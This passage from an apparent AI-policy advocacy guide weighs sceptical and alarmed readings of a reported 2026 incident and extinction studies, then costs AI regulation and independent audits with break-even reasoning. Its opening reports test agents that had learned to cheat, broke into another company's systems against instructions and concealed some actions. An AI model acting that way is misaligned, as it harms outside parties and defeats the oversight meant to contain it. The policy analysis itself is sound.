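*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, attributes the year's incidents mostly to poor oversight and engineering flaws that companies can fix with known security practices. The Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents OpenAI was testing acted of their own volition. Its two writers describe themselves as long-standing supporters of technological progress and claim no special knowledge of AI. They say that the agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI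 then gave them impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards deliberately switched off.

The sceptics are right that these conditions belong in any honest description. A reader who hears about the 700 attacking agents but not the missing safeguards will overestimate the danger from the products OpenAI sells. The number 700 is also less impressive than it sounds. If the agents ran on the same model, they had the same training and would tend to behave alike, whereas 700 human criminals would each have decided to commit a crime.

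But the sceptics' explanation is less reassuring than they suggest. The Breakthrough Journal compares such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits to see where it fails, but in this test the damage reached another company that had not agreed to take part. If known security practices would have prevented the damage, then one of the world's leading AI companies did not apply them while testing its own model for hacking skills. This supports a rule on how companies must contain such tests, whether or not the agents had anything like a will.

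The magazine also objects to the word "misaligned", because people use it both for models that follow a harmful instruction and for models that disobey a harmless one. Advocates can avoid this objection by writing that the agents broke into a company's systems against their instructions.

Nobody can get a rate from the incident. It proves that such a thing can happen, but a probability would also require the number of similar tests in which nothing went wrong, and the usual safeguards would have to be on if the claim is about ordinary products. "AI has escaped and is attacking companies" leaves out the test. "It was only a badly configured test" leaves out the victim. A fair version includes both:

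In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated to break into another company's systems without being told to. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and its containment failed. We infer that developers can't yet be relied on to contain their own most dangerous tests. We don't know how often agents would behave this way with safeguards on, and the incident does not show that they intend to harm people.

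An advocate who wants mandatory outside checks on test environments needs nothing stronger than this.

### Catastrophe or extinction?

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that p(doom) had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers and investors in September 2026. The Breakthrough Journal says this is the wrong question and that people should instead work out how a disaster would happen and name disasters such as an AI-assisted nuclear or biological attack. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it predicts mostly familiar dangers, and it argues that remedies are often more readily available than campaigners or their critics believe.

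The magazine's main example is a 2025 study from the think tank RAND, whose researchers tried to describe how AI could kill everyone. They ruled out extinction by nuclear war because, as the magazine points out, there are too few warheads to kill the whole human race. AI could still help to start such a war, and hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. A standard that excludes that outcome is plainly a poor one for safety policy, and the magazine's criticism on this point is hard to answer.

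The magazine also finds the study's reasoning arbitrary. RAND considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing very strong greenhouse gases on an industrial scale. The magazine asks why an AI able to take over that much industry could not also build more warheads.

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, gives a fuller account in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They found engineered pandemics plausible as an extinction threat, as well as the greenhouse gases. The main obstacle in a pandemic would be communities that isolate themselves. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave

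0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 survivors,

and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. He concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. A campaigner who cites RAND as proof of the danger and a sceptic who cites it as a refutation are therefore both misusing it. The researchers assessed what is possible and gave no probability.

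Some people who worry about extinction reply that the study used the wrong threshold. People who seize a country seldom kill everyone in it first. An AI that had gained lasting control over people could cause their extinction later, by any means and over any length of time, so the dangerous moment would be the loss of control. The reply is logically sound, but it moves the argument to a scenario where even less can be measured.

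A moral argument also supports treating extinction separately. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because extinction would also end everything that later generations might have done. A government that accepts this should spend something specifically on preventing extinction, even if it is much less likely than other catastrophes. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive will see little difference between the two wars.

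A briefing based on tests and incidents should start with the concrete catastrophe, because that is what the evidence is about. The laboratory trial is relevant to biological attacks by novices, and the break-in to hacking. An organisation that also fears extinction can say so in a separate paragraph, where it gives its evidence for that risk and admits what it doesn't know, so that readers don't mistake a finding about one threat for proof of the other.

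To check whether an incident belongs in that paragraph, advocates can compare it with the four things Vermeer's team concluded an AI would need to wipe out humanity: an objective that leads to extinction, control over the physical systems that would do the killing, the ability to get people to help it and to conceal its actions, and the ability to keep going after society had collapsed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face concealed some of their actions, but they had no known aim of killing anyone, controlled no weapons or factories, and depended entirely on OpenAI's computers.

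## Costing the proposal

A legislator who accepts that AI developers need outside auditors will ask what the audits would cost and who would pay. Few people have audited such a company, so advocates can't look up a price. They have to build the estimate from smaller quantities and show each one, so an opponent who disputes a figure can change it and recalculate the total.

### From a list of duties to a total

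1. Fix the baseline, including whatever other laws and voluntary promises already lead firms and governments to do.
2. Turn each duty in the bill into tasks, and say who has to carry them out.
3. Multiply quantities by prices, usually the number of firms, the hours each task takes and the cost of an hour.
4. Keep one-off costs apart from yearly costs.
5. Give a low, a central and a high value for every uncertain quantity, and mark the ones that are assumptions.
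6. Name the benefits that people would give up, even if nobody can price them.

The European Commission ordered a study of this kind before it proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, costed five requirements for an average AI system, one that took €170,000 to develop. For the requirement that a system be accurate and robust, they listed tasks such as calculating an accuracy score and testing the system against hostile inputs. These came to 4,750 minutes of staff time at €32 an hour:

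4,750 / 60 × €32 ≈ €2,533.

They added €5,000 for outside security testing and €3,200 for a twentieth of a data scientist's working year, bringing the subtotal to €10,733. All five requirements together cost €29,277 a year, or 17 per cent of the cost of developing the system.

Anyone can test the estimate because its steps are visible. Most experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the total only from €29,277 to about €40,000, because the listed staff time accounts for €10,977.

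An advocate should print one-off and yearly costs side by side, because a lobbyist can pick whichever figure suits the argument. In the same study, Renda and colleagues estimated what a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping products up to standard, would cost a firm of 100 people that had none. Setting one up and certifying one product would cost up to €330,050, and maintaining the system would cost €71,400 a year. The firm would therefore pay up to €401,450 in the first year and €71,400 in the second. Over five years it would pay up to €687,050, an average of at most about €137,000 a year.

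People argue most about the baseline, which is what developers would spend without the law. Suppose a developer already spends $3 million a year on outside testing, and a new law requires testing that costs $4 million. The law costs that developer $1 million, because it would spend the other $3 million anyway. But the baseline is a forecast, and if the developer was about to cancel its testing, the law costs it the full $4 million.

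### How one law came to cost €31 billion, or €2 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, published a much more alarming figure. Mueller (2021) wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent.

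Mueller drew on the Commission's study, which the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) had led. Two months later CEPS replied that he had misused it. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), he had probably applied the 17 per cent to all investment in AI, although the main duties covered only "high-risk" systems. CEPS added that he had not deducted the cost of work that firms already did.

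The study's yearly figures support this explanation. Added up for 2021 to 2025, they give these totals, before the cost of certification:

| Systems covered | Deduction for existing work and learning | Fast market growth | Slow market growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | No | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| All AI | Yes | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| 35% of AI | No | €11.0 billion | €4.8 billion |
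| 10% of AI | Yes | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

Most of the gap comes from the share of AI that counts as high-risk. Counting a tenth of AI instead of all of it divides the cost by ten, while slower market growth divides it by 2.3 and the deduction divides it by 1.3. Certification by an outside body would raise the €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion, which is still a seventh of Mueller's figure.

Mueller defended his figure to Tech Monitor by arguing that sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35 per cent of the European economy, and that the Commission's 10 per cent was arbitrary. The Commission answered that only some uses within those sectors were high-risk. CEPS points out that in education, for instance, the proposal covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Even 35 per cent would give a cost of €11 billion, so Mueller's defence does not support his figure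 of €31 billion.

He was right that the 10 per cent figure was uncertain. Renda and colleagues call it an assumption and write that the true share is unknown. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, also objected to it. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), he asked for a substitute assessment because he considered the definition of high-risk AI broad. The Commission's range was 5 to 15 per cent. With fast growth and the deduction, that gives €1.2 to €3.6 billion. Printing that range would have been more honest than either side's single figure.

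The deduction is also less reliable than it looks. Renda and colleagues cut the 2025 cost by 36 per cent by assuming that the best-prepared industry, information technology, could avoid half the cost, and that most other industries would largely catch up with it by 2025. Without the catching up, the deduction is only 9 per cent. Most of the deduction therefore represents firms getting better at compliance after the law takes effect, which may be a real saving but is different from work they would have done without the law.

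Mueller and the Commission also disagreed about whether to deduct existing work at all. The Commission said that companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller replied that if this were true, the law would hardly be needed, and the Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Mueller's reply points to a common inconsistency, though it doesn't justify counting the existing work as a cost. An advocate who deducts voluntary testing from the cost of a law can't also credit the law with the safety which that testing already provides, only with extra testing and with keeping companies from stopping.

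CEPS was less fair to Mueller on small firms. It complained that his "up to €400,000" differed from the study's numbers and that he had probably just added €330,000 and €71,400. But the study contains the same addition, and gives €401,450 as the upper cost for a firm of 100 people. Mueller's real mistake was to apply that figure to a small business, which Tech Monitor defines as one with up to 50 employees. For a firm of 50, Renda and colleagues estimated €216,000 to €319,000. They also broke their own baseline rule by counting the full €71,400 a year as a cost to firms that already have a quality system, even though they write that those firms would pay for its upkeep anyway.

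The European Commission published a lower figure than its consultants did. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the cost of compliance at €100 to €500 million by 2025, or at most 4 to 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2 to 5 per cent for verification. The consultants' figure is 17 per cent, or 11 per cent after their deduction. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff also left out the cost of quality management systems on the grounds that most AI companies already had them. That may be true of companies that make medical devices, but it is less likely to be true of a new software company.

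None of these totals includes the benefits given up. Renda and colleagues mention that firms would have to wait for certification before selling a product, but do not price the delay. ITIF (2021) lists deterred investment, slower adoption of digital technology and the emigration of entrepreneurs as costs beyond the €31 billion. The Commission expected gains from public trust and legal certainty, but Mueller denied there was evidence that trust was lacking. A consultants' report for the UK government calls estimating compliance costs an important first step, but adds that such estimates miss costs passed on to consumers, the loss of prohibited products and market uncertainty. An advocate who can't put a figure on such effects should still say whether each one raises or lowers the proposal's net cost.

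People also repeat figures of this kind without the assumptions behind them. In March 2026 an industry opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, cited an estimate by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. Renda and colleagues' upper figure for high-risk systems in 2025 was also €3.3 billion, but for the whole world. The match may be a coincidence, and anyone who wants to repeat the number as a European cost should first check whether it is.

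### Estimates for the American state laws

Official cost estimates for state AI laws tend to cover only what the state will spend. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 put the cost to the state's Department of Justice at "likely in the low millions of dollars annually". The analysis predates the September 2025 amendments, so its estimate is for an earlier version of the bill. The figure is useful for estimating a regulator's budget, but not what OpenAI or Google would spend on compliance.

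Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee from January 2027. The bill does not specify the amount, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The fee affects who pays but may not change the total cost. If it funds the regulator's staff, an estimate that includes both the fee and the staff's salaries counts the same money twice.

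Adding up separate estimates for California, New York and Illinois would cause a similar error. Mondaq advises developers that the main duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar enough for a single compliance programme. A company that publishes a safety framework for California has already done most of the work of producing one for the other two states. For that company, the cost of SB 315 comes mainly from requirements the other laws lack, especially the yearly independent audit.

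### Have past estimates been too high or too low?

Governments have estimated the costs of rules for decades, and researchers have checked some of those estimates. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and safety at work. It counts a prediction as accurate if it was within 25 per cent. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

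For rules from the two main American agencies, total costs came out below predictions largely because the rules changed less than expected. Officials had misjudged the baseline, or some firms had not complied. Predictions of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of a pollutant, were too low about as often as they were too high. When a rule changes less than expected, its benefits are probably smaller than predicted too. An advocate who tells a committee that regulation usually costs less than expected should add that it may also have achieved less.

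Costs did fall unexpectedly under rules that gave firms a financial incentive and let them choose how to respond. The best-known case is the American acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990. It capped power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions and let them trade permits. Chestnut and Mills (2005), in *A fresh look at the benefits and costs of the US acid rain program*, estimated that it would cost $3 billion a year in 2010, less than half of what the government had predicted in 1990. Trading helped, because the plants that could cut emissions most cheaply made the largest cuts. But deregulation had also made railways cheaper, so more plants could afford low-sulphur coal from the West, and some would have switched without the law.

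Public projects, by contrast, tend to cost more than predicted. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) examined 258 transport projects and found that almost nine in ten had exceeded their sponsors' estimates. The average overrun was 28 per cent. The researchers concluded that honest error could not explain such a consistent pattern, and that sponsors had understated costs to get projects approved. Computer systems carry a greater risk of extreme overruns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found an average overrun of 27 per cent in 1,471 information technology projects, but one in six overran by about 200 per cent.

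The difference can be explained by who supplies the numbers. Regulators get much of their cost data from the firms they regulate, which gain from high estimates, whereas the sponsor of a railway gains from a low one. An AI safety organisation that asks for money for CAISI is in the sponsor's position, so it should worry more about underestimating the cost, particularly if the request includes new computer systems. If it asks for a rule, companies will probably supply estimates that are too high, while its own may be too low.

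These records are a reason to widen a range, but not to shift it by a fixed percentage. The 28 rules are those that someone happened to study afterwards, and installing a filter on a chimney has little in common with auditing an AI company. The US Office of Management and Budget looked at 47 rules in 2005 and found a more mixed pattern, with agencies overestimating the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 and underestimating it for 14.

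### Yearly audits of the largest developers

From 1 January 2028, SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model above SB 53's computing threshold and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the National Law Review, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflicts, and must report on the company's internal controls and on whether it substantially complies with the law.

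Six companies have already agreed to hire external auditors under the White House accord. OpenAI has also endorsed SB 315 and published a framework designed to fit the three state laws. But the accord is voluntary, and its audits may be narrower than the ones Illinois wants. The central assumption for the baseline is that half of the Illinois work would happen anyway.

Mondaq reports that only a handful of models were above the computing threshold in mid-2026, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027. Companies usually train several, so 30 models would mean about ten developers at three models each, or 15 at two each. The accord's six signatories are a rough minimum for the number of developers. Some companies that train such models may not pass the revenue test.

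**The price of an audit.** Renda and colleagues used rates of €300 to €400 an hour for outside assessors, or about $350 to $470 at their exchange rate. People who can audit a frontier developer are scarcer, so the central rate here is $500. The number of hours is much less certain. The study's longest audit of a quality system, at a firm of 100 people, took 42 days, or about 315 hours. A frontier developer is many times larger and its products are harder to test, so the central assumption here is 5,000 hours, or about six months of work for five people. The developer's staff must also find documents and answer questions, at an assumed $200 an hour.

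The European Commission planned five posts at EU level for the AI Act. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)206* (2024) gives a staff budget of €0.76 million a year, which would be €152,000 a post, or about $179,000. The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 people. If Illinois needed a similar number, its regulator's staff would cost between $0.2 million and $4.5 million a year, which is consistent with California's "low millions".

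| Quantity | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 6 | 10 | 15 | Accord signatories; projected models, with an assumed number per developer |
| Auditor hours per developer | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | Assumption |
| Auditor's hourly rate | $350 | $500 | $1,000 | EU rates for the low value; the others are assumptions |
| Developer's staff hours per auditor hour | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Assumption |
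| Share of the work done anyway | 75% | 50% | 0% | Assumption |
| Regulator's staff | 1 | 5 | 25 | Commission's estimates, applied to Illinois by assumption |

With the central values, one developer's audit costs

5,000 × $500 + 5,000 × $200 = $3.5 million a year.

Ten developers would spend $35 million a year. Half of that would pay for work they would do anyway, which leaves $17.5 million. The regulator would spend another $0.9 million, so the total new cost is about $18.4 million a year.

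Each developer would also have a one-off cost for organising its records before the first audit. If that takes each developer 2,500 staff hours, and half of this work would also happen anyway, it adds $2.5 million for all ten developers. The total cost from 2028 to 2032 would then be about $94 million, without adjusting for inflation or discounting later years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

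| Assumption changed | Yearly total at its low value | Yearly total at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor hours per developer | $4.4 million | $70.9 million |
| Share of the work done anyway | $35.9 million (none) | $9.6 million (75%) |
| Auditor's hourly rate | $14.6 million | $30.9 million |
| Developers covered | $11.4 million | $27.1 million |
| Developer's staff hours | $15.9 million | $23.4 million |
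| Regulator's staff | $17.7 million | $22.0 million |

The length of the audit affects the total cost far more than any other assumption. The cost is $0.9 million a year with every assumption at its cheapest value and $424 million a year with every assumption at its most expensive. Both extremes require six guesses to be wrong in the same direction, so neither is a good headline figure.

The law does not specify how many hours an audit should take, which is the most important number in the cost estimate. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Mondaq, but auditors have had little time to develop any for frontier models. A 1,000-hour audit might consist mostly of reading the company's documents, while a 20,000-hour audit could include testing its models and the security of its test environments. An advocate who quotes the price of the shorter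 audit should claim only the protection that audit would provide.

The number of developers could also change the total, for reasons that have little to do with Illinois. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make in implementing that law. If Congress required equivalent audits, developers would have to pay for them whatever Illinois did, and SB 315 would add almost no cost.

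The audit does not delay a model's release, so customers lose little. The main loss is the auditors' time. Ten audits of 5,000 hours each would take about 26 people working full time for a year, and the most expensive case would take more than 150. Many qualified people would otherwise test models for CAISI, for non-profits such as METR or for the developers themselves. Renda and colleagues found that suitable assessors were already in extremely short supply in Europe. A shortage in America would raise the hourly rate, at least in the first years.

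Some developers might not comply. The maximum penalty for failing to get an audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, both less than the audit's central cost estimate of $3.5 million. A large company would probably not risk its reputation to save that sum. Still, the estimate assumes full compliance, as did many of the predictions that turned out too high.

The burden would be small for most of the companies covered. For a developer with just over $500 million in revenue, $3.5 million is 0.7 per cent of revenue. In the most expensive case, one developer would pay $28 million a year. For a developer of the same size, that is 5.6 per cent of revenue and a good reason to complain.

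For a committee, the estimate could read:

> Yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers would cost about $18 million a year more than those companies and the state would otherwise spend. Developers would pay nearly all of it. We assume ten developers, 5,000 hours of auditors' time for each, and that half of this work would happen without the law. The estimate depends most on the length of each audit. At 1,000 hours the cost would be about $4 million a year, and at 20,000 hours about $71 million. Nobody has yet carried out audits under this law, and we will replace our assumptions with real figures after the first audits in 2028.

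## Comparing the cost with the risk

Yearly audits would cost about $18 million. Whether they are worth it depends on how much harm they would prevent, which nobody has measured. But an advocate can work out how much harm they would have to prevent to justify the cost, and ask whether that amount is believable.

### The smallest cut that pays

Suppose a measure costs *C* a year and lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by *r*. If the disaster would cost *L*, the measure saves *r* × *L* a year on average. It is worth its cost when *r* × *L* is at least *C*, so the break-even risk reduction is

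*r* = *C* / *L*.

For a measure that costs $50 million a year and a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, this gives

$50 million / $1 trillion = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 a year.

If the chance of the disaster was 20 in 20,000 a year, the measure would have to bring it down to 19 in 20,000.

The next table shows the same calculation for the audits, using the central estimate of $18.4 million a year and the totals for much shorter and much longer audits.

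| Loss if the disaster happens | 1,000-hour audits ($4.4 million) | 5,000-hour audits ($18.4 million) | 20,000-hour audits ($70.9 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 230 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 14 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 1,400 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

The smallest loss, $1 billion, is roughly where SB 53's definition of a catastrophe begins. To justify their cost, the audits would have to prevent about one disaster of that size every 54 years, which would be hard for a law that covers ten companies. If each disaster caused a $1 trillion loss, they would have to prevent only one every 54,000 years.

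The loss can include deaths, which American agencies price using the value of a statistical life. They derive this value from what people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept to slightly increase it. At about $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths come to $1 trillion.

### Why it asks less of the evidence

A full cost-benefit calculation needs the probability of the disaster with and without the measure. For AI, both would be elicited probabilities, and the benefit would depend on the small difference between two very uncertain numbers. A break-even calculation needs only the cost of the measure and the loss from the disaster. The audience then has to judge whether the measure reduces the probability by more than the break-even amount, which is easier than estimating the reduction itself.

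People who disagree about the danger can therefore still agree on a measure. Say one senator puts the chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster at 1 in 50 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 2,000. 5,000-hour audits would be worthwhile to the first senator if they prevented about 0.1 per cent of such disasters, and to the second if they prevented about 4 per cent, and each might believe that the audits would prevent that many.

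Federal agencies already use this method. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) presents it as a way to combine a quantitative analysis with benefits that economists can't yet price. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for counter-terrorism rules because nobody knows the odds of an attack.

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's official guidance on how agencies should analyse their rules. The 2003 version is in force. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), President Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate it. Under the 2003 text, an agency that expects important benefits it can't quantify should carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis to work out how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile.

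The 2023 version also allowed break-even analysis, so the change of version matters more for discounting. Under the 2003 text, agencies discount future benefits at 3 and 7 per cent a year, while the 2023 text used 2 per cent. A dollar of harm avoided ten years from now counts as 51 cents at 7 per cent and 82 cents at 2 per cent. To justify its cost at the 7 per cent rate, a measure that costs money now and protects people in ten years must cut the risk by about twice as much as it would without discounting. The text is still under debate. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports updating the circular, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

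Circular A-4 applies to rules that federal agencies write, so neither Congress nor Illinois has to follow it. Citing it is still useful, because an opponent can't easily dismiss the break-even calculation as an activist's trick. But passing the test would not be enough for a federal rule at present, since Trump's order also requires agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for each new one.

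The calculation can also show that a measure isn't worth its cost. In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied it to the increase in US homeland security spending since 2001. They found that the extra spending would be worthwhile only if it dealt with more than four attacks a day like the failed car bombing in Times Square. Advocates who use the method should be prepared for a similar result.

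### What the advocate still has to show

Even when the threshold is low, advocates still need evidence that the measure meets it. "The audits need to cut the risk by only 1 in 54,000" sounds modest, and many readers will accept it without asking how an audit prevents a disaster.

A measure also can't remove more risk than there is. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is below 1 in 5,400, audits of 5,000 hours can't pay for themselves by preventing such disasters, even if they prevent every one. To break even, they would have to prevent 18 per cent of them if the chance is 1 in 1,000, or about 2 per cent if it is 1 in 100.

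The advocate should set out the steps between the measure and the harm. For the audits, with invented figures for a $1 trillion disaster:

- The yearly chance that a covered developer's model causes one is 1 in 1,000.
- A quarter of these disasters would start from a weakness that an auditor could see, such as a badly isolated test environment.
- Auditors would find a fifth of those weaknesses before the disaster, counting only the ones that nobody else would have found.
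- Developers would fix half of what the auditors found.

The reduction is then

0.001 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000 a year.

This reduction passes the threshold of 1 in 54,000, but only just. If any one of the four figures were halved, the reduction would fall to 1 in 80,000, which would not pass. So for someone who accepts these figures, the audit law is a closer call than the threshold alone suggests. The list is still useful, because a committee can ask a security engineer about the second and third steps, and can improve the fourth by requiring developers to fix what auditors find.

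The third step leaves out weaknesses that others would have found because the cost estimate left out the work that developers would do anyway.

### Jones: 16 per cent of GDP, or nothing

Some economists have attempted a full calculation of cost against risk. In the best-known attempt, Charles Jones of Stanford asks how much of its income a country should spend to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

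Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with COVID-19. The disease killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's GDP by cutting back economic activity to avoid it. He doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount. He then values a life at $10 million, so that a person would pay 1 per cent of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. This is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP (about $85,000).

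People should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model, this means that

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where *s* is the share of income that goes on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is in years of average consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With values that Jones considers low, the right-hand side is

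0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

so the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income.

His full calculation lets effectiveness and risk change as spending rises. The baseline case assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent, ten years from now, if nobody acts. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

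| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 |
| A future generation as large as today's population also counts | 29.5 |

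Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges, such as 0 to 2 per cent for the risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little.

That third deserves more attention than the average. With the other parameters at their baseline values, the best spending in Jones's equations is zero once the risk falls below about 0.24 per cent over the ten years. If the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament are spread evenly up to 2100, the AI experts' 3 per cent becomes about 0.39 per cent a decade, for which the best spending is between 5 and 6 per cent of GDP, while the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent becomes about 0.05 per cent a decade, for which it is zero. A government following the model would first have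 to choose between the two groups of forecasters, and nobody has a good way to do that.

The assumption about effectiveness is even weaker. People have at least been asked how likely extinction is, but there is no evidence on what fraction of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and it is hard to imagine what the money would buy.

Jones is fairly modest about the result. He told Gilson (2026), for an article on Stanford's business school website, that he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, over 3,000 times what the full version of CAISI would cost, so the paper is a poor argument for CAISI's budget in particular. It does make a decent case that serious spending could be justified if there is even a small risk of extinction and the spending reduces it. The summary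 "A Stanford economist says we should spend 8 per cent of GDP on AI safety" leaves out both conditions.

### Shulman and Thornley: $400 billion for a tenth of a point

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate the cost of a list of actual measures, which is closer to what an advocate has to do. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people and are caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. They add up published estimates, mostly by the philosopher Toby Ord, and get a risk of 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. They expect their measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

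They work out the benefit as follows:

1. In a world of 9 billion people, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. Cutting its chance by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. For 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
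4. If the protection arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

So the benefit exceeds the cost. Their preferred assumptions are a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate. Under these assumptions, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

They were careful to choose low values for everything that economists know how to measure, but the 0.1 points are their own judgement. To support it, they ask readers to picture a huge set of worlds that match what we know of ours, and say it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more space.

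It helps to turn their sum into a break-even figure. The measures are worth $400 billion if they cut the decade's risk by

0.1 × 400 / 646 ≈ 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600.

That is about 3 per cent of the risk they start from. If the real risk is a tenth of their figure and the measures remove the same proportion of it, the cut is about 0.01 points. That is worth about $65 billion, which is less than the package costs. Their preferred values for lives and discounting raise the benefit to about $160 billion, which is still less than the cost.

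Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs in the paper's package, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. The paper is therefore weak support for any particular AI law.

The most convincing calculation is in a footnote about pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points a year is worth

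0.002 × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year.

Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of around 1 per cent a year. The measures would have to remove a fifth of that risk to justify their cost. Readers can check the 1 per cent estimate against history without believing any forecast about extinction. AI has no comparable historical record yet, though a few more years of incidents might provide one for cyberattacks.

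Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, get their result without counting future generations. They do so deliberately, because they think an argument based on all the people who might ever live "overshoots". It would also justify cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, which no democracy would accept.

### When the loss is large enough to justify anything

Leaving out future people doesn't fully solve the problem. At $10 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. Dividing the audits' yearly cost by that amount gives a break-even figure of 1 in 180 million a year. Almost any proposal, even a bad one, would pass such a test. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason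 enough to believe in God.

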